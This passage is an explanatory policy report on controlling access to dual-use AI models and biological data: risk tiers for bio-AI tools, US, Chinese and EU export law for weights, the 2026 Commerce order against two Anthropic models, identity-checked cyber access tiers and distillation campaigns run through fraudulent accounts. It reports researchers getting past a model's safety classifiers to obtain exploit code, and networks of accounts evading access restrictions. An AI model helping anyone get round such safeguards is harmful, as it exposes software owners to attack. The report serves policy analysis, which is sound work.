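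Delays in access matter most during an epidemic, a problem that a University of Virginia author raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone would first have to decide that the outbreak was significant, and scientists might need the data most in the days before that decision.

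### Restricting the models

Carter and Butchello propose a similar system for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. They consulted developers and biosecurity experts and sorted tools into four levels of risk. The checks on a user depend on the tool's level and on whether the user will download it or only query it on the provider's servers.

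| Risk | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not yet validated in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
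| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Hosted access warrants lighter customer screening because the provider keeps control of the model. The provider can, for example, investigate an unusual number of queries or refuse to produce designs for a dangerous virus.

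The checks become more demanding with each level. For level 2, the provider confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. For level 3, it might hold a video call or inspect a government identity document, and it would look for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. For level 4, it would examine grant documents or ask a colleague about the project. Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from the customer checks used by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

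Withholding a model's weights may do little to restrict access if the developer publishes the code and training data, because a skilled user with enough computing power could train an equivalent model. Restrictions on data and on models therefore depend on each other.

Some developers separate access to a hosted model from access to its weights. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, on the company's servers, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, to selected researchers. Companies also have commercial reasons to limit access, so such restrictions are not always evidence of concern about weapons.

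*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a review of a model's risks and benefits before training whenever developers plan to use sensitive biological data or can reasonably expect the model to gain a dangerous capability.

### How many tools have safeguards

These systems are still rare. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11 tools, had any safeguard. But most biological models developed so far pose no substantial risk, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, and harmless tools don't need safeguards.

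A second survey, focused on the more dangerous tools, found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Its researchers rated 23% of those 57 (about 13 tools) as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of the high-risk tools (eight) were fully open source. The sample is too small to estimate a precise rate for the field, but eight fully open tools are enough to matter because a malicious user needs only one that works. Chan and colleagues report that the survey also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how accessible it was. Developers did not seem to be restricting access to the riskier tools more tightly.

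### Borrowed accounts, missing credentials and false purposes

An approved user can lend out an account, or a thief can steal it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest physical security keys and software that looks for odd behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or a surge of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. They also suggest planting decoy records that no legitimate project would need. These measures could catch a thief, but the software needs good data on normal behaviour to avoid flagging innocent people, and recognising users by how they type takes months of observation. The owner of a security key can still hand it over. None of these measures can stop an approved user from copying a downloaded dataset for a friend, so the secure environments matter more at the highest levels.

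Strict checks can also shut out honest researchers. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. A scientist at a small laboratory may have few publications, no institutional email address and no office that handles signatures. The people they interviewed suggested flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and human reviewers who could consider an unusual applicant's explanation.

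Hosted access could also help, since it allows lighter checks and spares users the cost of running a large model. However, someone has to pay for the servers and reviewers, and many academic developers lack the money or staff. Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. Others might hesitate to identify themselves on any platform because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

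The hardest objection is that verifying who someone is doesn't prove what they intend to do. Carter and Butchello propose asking for more evidence of purpose as the risk rises. Someone who has invented a project can write a convincing paragraph about it, but would find it harder to produce a grant and a colleague who confirms the work. A scientist with a real project could still use the same model for something else, and Carter and Butchello accept that decisions will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgement of the people who make them. One of the researchers in the race science case similarly told the Times that NIH's data was vulnerable because scientific institutions "sort of assume good faith in people".

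## Does export control law reach a download?

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before sending certain things abroad or to certain people. NIH's ban on applicants from China, Russia and four other countries covers only NIH's own data, whereas US export controls cover almost anything an American company might send abroad, including files. However, these controls largely stop applying when a developer posts a model for everyone to download, though they do apply when the developer sells the same model privately to a foreign firm.

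### What the regulations cover

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that keeps the Entity List, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has authority over it. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign products with enough controlled American content, and some foreign products made directly from certain American technology.

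If an item is subject to the EAR, BIS could require a licence for it, and BIS's rules about particular users and uses apply. But not every such item needs a licence. For example, an American company can ship office chairs to France without one, although the chairs are subject to the EAR.

A model file can be subject to the EAR because of its origin or its location. If a Brazilian firm buys weights from an American developer and sends them to a firm in Egypt, the EAR still covers the second transfer. A Chinese model on a server in Virginia is also subject to the EAR, unless an exclusion applies, because it is in the United States. If BIS began to control open-weight models, an American marketplace could therefore need licences for foreign-made models.

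A foreign product with American software inside is subject to the EAR only if the controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A $1,000 Canadian product that includes $200 of controlled American software (20%) would ordinarily be outside the EAR when shipped to India but subject to it when shipped to Iran. This calculation is awkward for derivative models, because a developer who blends the weights of two models has no obvious way to work out how much of the result's value came from either.

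### When an exporter needs a licence

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code. BIS once gave some model weights the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. In export law, "technology" means know-how rather than goods or software. Each entry lists the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99.

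An item can need a licence because of its destination alone. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about foreign companies' use of chips over the internet, added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Even most EAR99 items need a licence for Cuba, Iran and a few other destinations.

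Exporters call the Entity List and the rule on chemical and biological weapons catch-all controls, because they can require a licence even for an item that isn't on the control list. Even if an exporter doesn't know of a forbidden use or user, BIS can impose the requirement on that company alone by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first changing the list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

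Transfers inside the United States can count as exports too. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an American laboratory could need a licence to let a foreign employee copy a controlled model.

### What an exporter must notice

Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows, so BIS defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which it can infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Commerce Department's know-your-customer guidance, which is part of the regulations, lists "red flags" that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. One is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers ordered for a small bakery. Others are a buyer who turns down routine installation and training, and a freight company named as the final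 destination.

If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally take the customer's word, much as a bank can rely on a company's account of who owns it. The exporter has to resolve any red flags before going ahead, and it may not tell its sales staff to avoid learning facts that might raise them.

Exporters can also ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer names the users, describes the purpose and promises not to pass the item to anyone else without permission. When Commerce issued guidance on advanced chips in May 2025, the compliance-data company Kharon concluded that exporters would have to verify these statements and look for hidden Chinese ownership.

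Officials may check in person before approving a licence or after the goods arrive. R Street describes physical methods such as tracking inventories by serial number, assessing the security of storage sites and visiting buyers. An inspector who finds all 50 machines that a buyer ordered has good evidence that the buyer hasn't diverted them, but finding a model file on the buyer's server doesn't show whether there are copies elsewhere.

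An exporter has even less information when downloads are ungated, because it cannot tell whether a product fits the buyer's business without knowing what that business is.

### The published exclusion

These duties generally don't apply to open-weight models, because of an exclusion in section 734.7 of the regulations. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, software or technology is "published" when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can happen in a public library, at an open conference, through a subscription that anyone can buy or on a public website. A page that offers weights to everyone, under a licence that lets users share copies, easily fits the definition.

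The Entity List restricts exports of items subject to the EAR, and a published model is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese military laboratory on the list can therefore download an American open-weight model, and the developer generally needs no licence even if it expects this to happen. The developer doesn't need permission to publish either. According to R Street, a 2026 executive order on testing the most advanced ("frontier") models explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

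Some export controls apply to people instead of items. Americans must not support the spread of weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and this can apply even when the product involved isn't subject to the EAR. An American engineer who fine-tuned an open-weight model for a foreign missile programme could break this rule, even though anyone may download the model. The rule restricts the engineer's help, so it would not stop the programme's own staff from doing the same work.

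Gated models are harder to classify because section 734.7 has no provision for them. If approval is automatic and the licence allows sharing, anyone can get the files and pass them on, which looks like publication. If the author turns some applicants away or forbids users to share the files, the model probably isn't published, and a download from abroad is probably an export. An author who seriously screens applicants may therefore take on legal duties that they would avoid by giving the model to everyone.

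### Encryption and gun files

BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion for published material, covering encryption software and some files used to make guns. It could follow either approach to make an exception for model weights.

A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is subject to the EAR until its publisher meets the conditions in section 742.15(b) of the regulations. For years, publishers had to email BIS and the National Security Agency a copy of the code or its web address. Since 2021, BIS has required the email only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Once the source code qualifies, the program compiled from it is also outside the EAR, provided the program is public.

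Under this system, officials learn what someone has published and where to find it, but nobody checks who downloads it. A similar rule for powerful open-weight models would let the government test a model on the day of its release, or earlier if the rule included a waiting period. The rule would help the government prepare for misuse but would not keep the model from any particular user.

Under the gun exception, a file posted online remains subject to the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting machine to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. People can still publish general descriptions of how guns work. Model weights are more like the gun file than a scientific article, since a person with suitable hardware can run a model without understanding it.

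BIS could therefore write another exception for dangerous models. But a public web page is available in almost every country, so a developer would need permission covering all of them before posting. In practice this would be a licence to publish, and opponents would challenge it under American free-speech law. The exception also wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer who had used no controlled American technology and posted the model on ModelScope.

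### The attempt to list model weights

BIS has tried once to put model weights on its control list. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, created code 4E091 for some weights, but it mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the rule required a licence for chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers with different levels of access.

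The threshold for 4E091 was 10^26 training operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would take about 116 days. Only developers with very large data centres could have trained a model that met the threshold.

Another law firm, Thompson Hine (2025), describes the new control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, and a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The control excluded published weights, so it would not have affected any open download. A developer above the threshold could have needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign bank, yet could have posted them for the whole world without one. This gap might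 have mattered less in practice, because companies rarely want to give away their most expensive models.

The entry for weights also gave BIS some control over cloud computing. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS presumed some rented computing services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. If a Chinese company trained a model on an American provider's servers, the provider could be exporting the weights when the company transferred them to China.

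The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also promised a formal notice and a replacement. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the change as a move from broad licensing towards narrower, risk-based controls.

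BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, as part of its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. This withdrew the worldwide licence requirement and the Diffusion Rule's other changes. An American company selling a private model abroad is again mostly subject to the general rules on countries, users and uses, unless BIS sends it a letter.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment.

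According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights), or capability in the global top ten. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reportedly exceed the parameter threshold, according to Stan's *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (2026).

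Unlike a fixed number, a rank-based threshold adjusts automatically as models improve. But a developer can't control its model's rank, which depends on what rivals release and which tests the ministry counts. A model could therefore fall under the controls one month and not the next without changing.

According to the same post, the draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Some entries concern what a technology does. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) list AI-driven generation of malicious code among the proposed bans and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the proposed restrictions.

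The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the main question was whether restricted technology moved out of China. Installing a restricted model locally for a customer abroad would count as an export. Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model) would not. A Chinese company that installed the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control there. By contrast, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated hosted access as an export.

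Stan reports that the draft exempts open-source technology, but the ministry describes a narrower exemption. Technology that developers have already made public would fall outside the controls. A developer making a new open-source release of restricted AI technology would report it, get an automatic licence and be able to export almost immediately. The ministry would therefore learn about a major release before or as it happened, much as American officials learned about encryption code, and could make the process stricter later.

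A temporary registration requirement has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must identify the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use, and the expected price. Each exporter has to decide for itself whether its technology is covered, according to the spokesperson's answers published by the news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026).

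Those details suit a contract between two companies. A developer who posts weights for everyone has no single recipient or destination, and can't know what every user will do. Yuyuan Tantian nevertheless claimed within a week that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained rights to release their models openly and license them overseas. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. If the claim is right, developers can register open releases, but the use they state can't serve as a check on the people who download the models.

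### The European Union

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 resembles the American system. Member states issue licences under a common control list, and sending a file abroad electronically can count as an export. Catch-all rules can require a licence for an unlisted item, for example when a national authority tells the exporter that the item may be for chemical weapons. But the list does not control software or technology "in the public domain", which the regulation defines much as the American exclusion does. Under this definition, copyright restrictions alone don't take an item out of the public domain, so open-weight models generally fall outside the EU's list too, even though their developers keep the copyright.

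### One model sold, gated and posted

Suppose an American company trains a model that finds flaws in factory control software. The model isn't on the control list, BIS hasn't sent the company a letter, and an engineering firm in Malaysia wants a copy.

If the company sells the weights privately to a Malaysian firm, the model is subject to the EAR as EAR99. The company checks the firm and its owners against the Entity List, asks what the firm will do with the model and looks for red flags. It can probably send the file without a licence if the firm maintains factories. If the firm says the model is for a missile programme, the company must apply for a licence or refuse the sale. The firm would also need American permission to send the weights on to Iran, but BIS would have difficulty detecting such a transfer.

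If the company manually approves access to the model and forbids users to share it, the same rules probably apply to every foreign applicant. The company must then make these judgements from a web form, perhaps thousands of times. An applicant who writes "missile guidance" in the purpose box has given the company knowledge of a forbidden use, but an answer of "education" gives it little reason to refuse.

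This could help explain why Meta rejected one request for its SAM 3 models. The applicant had named the Harbin Institute of Technology in the request, and the Commerce Department put that university on the Entity List in 2020. An American company needs a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR, and Meta's gated weights may well qualify. Meta hasn't given its reason, and it may have had a different one.

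If the company posts the model openly, the published exclusion applies. The Malaysian firm, the missile programme and the Harbin researcher can all download it, and the company doesn't need to know they exist. The company has more legal duties when it gives the model to one known customer than when it gives it to everyone.

### Do controls need a physical chokepoint?

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, meaning places that goods or users must pass through and where someone can stop them. Its example is the order to Anthropic. A hosted model has no inventory to count or warehouse to visit, people can hide their location, and an American user can forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

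The argument is strong for what happens after delivery, and stronger for weights than for the hosted models R Street discusses. But R Street's example also shows a chokepoint that isn't physical. Anthropic shut off both models for every user within hours, though it had no way to identify which users were foreigners and which were Americans.

R Street also argues that know-your-customer duties do not legally apply to AI companies because they come from banking law. It is right that the banking rules do not apply, but BIS uses the same phrase for its export guidance, which applies to an AI company whenever it exports something subject to the EAR.

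Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal site Lawfare, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and only there. Private sales support this argument because the seller can withhold the file without a customs officer's help. The market for advanced chips also supports it because chips are physical goods that officials can count. Chip controls can make it harder for a foreign company to train the next model, but they do little about a model that already exists, especially if a smaller version runs on an ordinary computer.

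Under both arguments, export controls are not useful for ungated downloads. They differ over the stage before publication, when the developer holds the only copies and can still refuse a buyer. How much a refusal achieves depends on what else the buyer can get. If the American company turned the Malaysian firm away, the firm could look on Hugging Face for a model derived from GLM-5.3. At least one such model, advertised for offensive hacking, was still available there in November.

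## How well do identity checks work when the model stays on its developer's servers?

Customer screening should work best with hosted access, because a provider that makes a mistake at sign-up can later close the account. But there may still be much the provider doesn't know about its users, as the order Anthropic received in June 2026 shows.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software.

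The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

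Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in Chicago, who fell under the order, and cut off an American on holiday in Paris, who did not. Passports would not have settled every case either, because the export regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign. A French citizen with a green card could have kept access, but only by showing Anthropic the card.

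The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

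Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But a nationality check is a poor remedy for a flaw in the safeguards, because Americans could have exploited the same flaw and a foreign service could have used an American's account.

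On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality, only that the user belonged to an approved organisation.

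Commerce withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, although it interrupts harmless coding work more often. Every user got the repaired version at once, which would be impossible with downloaded copies. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, and presumes the company was trying to comply with the order.

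### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Neither provision states that using a hosted model counts as an export.

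Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is not an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

The essay predicts that Commerce will respond by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory that collects enough answers can acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. But the regulations already address a similar problem in ordinary software. With enough work, skilled engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the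 United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release merely because distillation is possible.

That comparison helps mainly with foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 are stronger evidence, and Mayer Brown says the industry has relied on them. Under these opinions, using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Its supporters seem to have thought BIS lacked that authority, although legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

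The government's best argument concerns the model's answers rather than its weights. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework "at least" facially plausible, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them. Commerce could then defend a ban on all foreign users as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters didn't reliably block such answers.

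Under this theory, the dispute is partly factual, because the case for a blanket ban is weaker if the filters work. The theory also fits the order badly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The order therefore applied equally to a foreign intelligence officer and to the Canadian staff of Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5.

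Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export.

Members of Congress also asked, in a letter dated 18 June, whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

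### Identity checks for stronger cyber tools

Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily use identity checks to decide who gets weaker safeguards. They need these checks for security work, because a company's own tester and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. A classifier that sees only the request can't reliably tell them apart, and blocking both makes the model much less useful to defenders.

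Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. OpenAI says its programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber and now part of its Daybreak security products, has two. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's checks for individuals include a government ID and a know-your-customer check.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company asks for |
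|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organisations, also a business registration number; a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of offensive testing, such as professional certifications, and a statement that staff have passed background checks |
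| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, the ID checks and a physical security key; for organisations, a company-level review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation, its security work and its intended use |

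The higher tiers require more than proof of identity. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It relies on the applicant's word for some of the other requirements, including background checks on staff.

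Developers continue to supervise users after approving them. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI cancels an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. It also keeps some safeguards on for approved users and forbids them to share their access with customers.

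Anthropic has found a way to depend less on screening. Since August, customers of its Claude Security product have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. An attacker who submitted someone else's code could still learn its flaws, but would get no help exploiting them.

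The checks make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access to Daybreak Blue for the people affected and told them to apply again. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though the ID check succeeded, and that Anthropic had accepted them immediately. One complaint can't establish an error rate. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the measures won't prevent all misuse.

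A wrong refusal does less harm here than on a marketplace, because the rejected applicant can still use the ordinary model with its usual safeguards. Anthropic also lets the applicant try again after seven days, which a rejected user on Hugging Face can't do.

### Networks of false accounts

Most customers never apply for these programmes, and an ordinary account requires much less proof. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

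Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. Programmes that verify their members can therefore attract fraud if membership brings privileges and the checks are weak.

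Anthropic caught the campaigns mainly by watching how accounts behaved. Many sent near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow ability, and some shared payment methods or operated in sync. Request metadata led investigators to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

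A larger campaign followed. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is roughly 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day if spread evenly, which a busy office worker might also send. A per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would have annoyed many honest customers.

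These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise them, because it was asking the government for help with a practice that current export controls don't cover, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI has made a similar complaint to a House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the legal site Just Security.

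If the figures are roughly right, sign-up checks stopped few determined customers, but monitoring made their work slow, expensive and traceable. Copying a hosted model's abilities took thousands of accounts and millions of requests, which gave Anthropic many chances to notice, whereas downloading a gated open-weight model takes only one convincing account that lasts until the download finishes.

### GLM-5.2 and the customers who lost access

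A refused customer can also go elsewhere. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the Chinese developer Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, as the market's response to the order. They note that anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware.

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and released the weights for download on 16 June, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Some subscribers had been testing the model since about two days before the wider launch, 新智元 reported on 14 June in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026). Z.ai had therefore built the model before Commerce sent its letter. Commerce's order may have affected the timing, since 13 June was a Saturday, an unusual day for a launch. Lambert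 (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought Z.ai was seizing a marketing opportunity.

The release shows that foreign customers had a capable alternative beyond the reach of Lutnick's letter, but not that many of them switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. An 18-day shutdown can't explain growth over so long a period. A count of Fable 5 users who moved to GLM-5.2 in June and stayed there after 1 July would be better evidence, but Graylin and Rosenwasser don't offer one.

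GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute either. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 1,266 on a test of preparing business documents, against 1,587 for Fable 5. The scores use chess's Elo system, in which a gap that size normally means the weaker side wins about one contest in seven. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never switched off, scored 1,356, so a customer who wanted the best remaining model for this kind of work could have stayed with Anthropic, though price or fear of another shutdown might have led them to switch. The test is also weak evidence about hacking ability, which was the government's concern.

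GLM-5.2's files take up 1.51 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so many people use it through a hosting company. Willison found nine providers offering it on OpenRouter, mostly at $1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, compared with $5 for Opus 4.8. Each provider can check its customers and close their accounts, as Anthropic can. But a customer rejected by one provider can try the other eight, and anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model without a provider.

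## What do the rules on chemical precursors show?

A chemical company can't watch how customers use its products the way Anthropic can watch how customers use its models. Once a drum of solvent leaves the warehouse, the seller has no more control over it than Hugging Face has over a downloaded model. Governments have nonetheless regulated sales of precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs and explosives, for decades. Most buyers are harmless, since precursors also have ordinary uses, such as acetone in nail varnish remover. The rules try to identify the few dangerous customers at the point of sale, as customer screening would have to do at the point of download.

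### Drug precursors in the United States

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps two lists of chemicals. List I covers important ingredients of drugs, such as ephedrine, a decongestant that people also use to make methamphetamine. List II consists mainly of solvents and other supplies, such as acetone. A company generally has to register with the DEA before it distributes List I chemicals, but not List II chemicals.

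Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines*, the seller must then identify the buyer, and the buyer must show proof of identity. The seller must also record the date, the parties, the amount and form of the chemical, and the method of transfer, and keep the record for two years in case federal officials want to inspect it.

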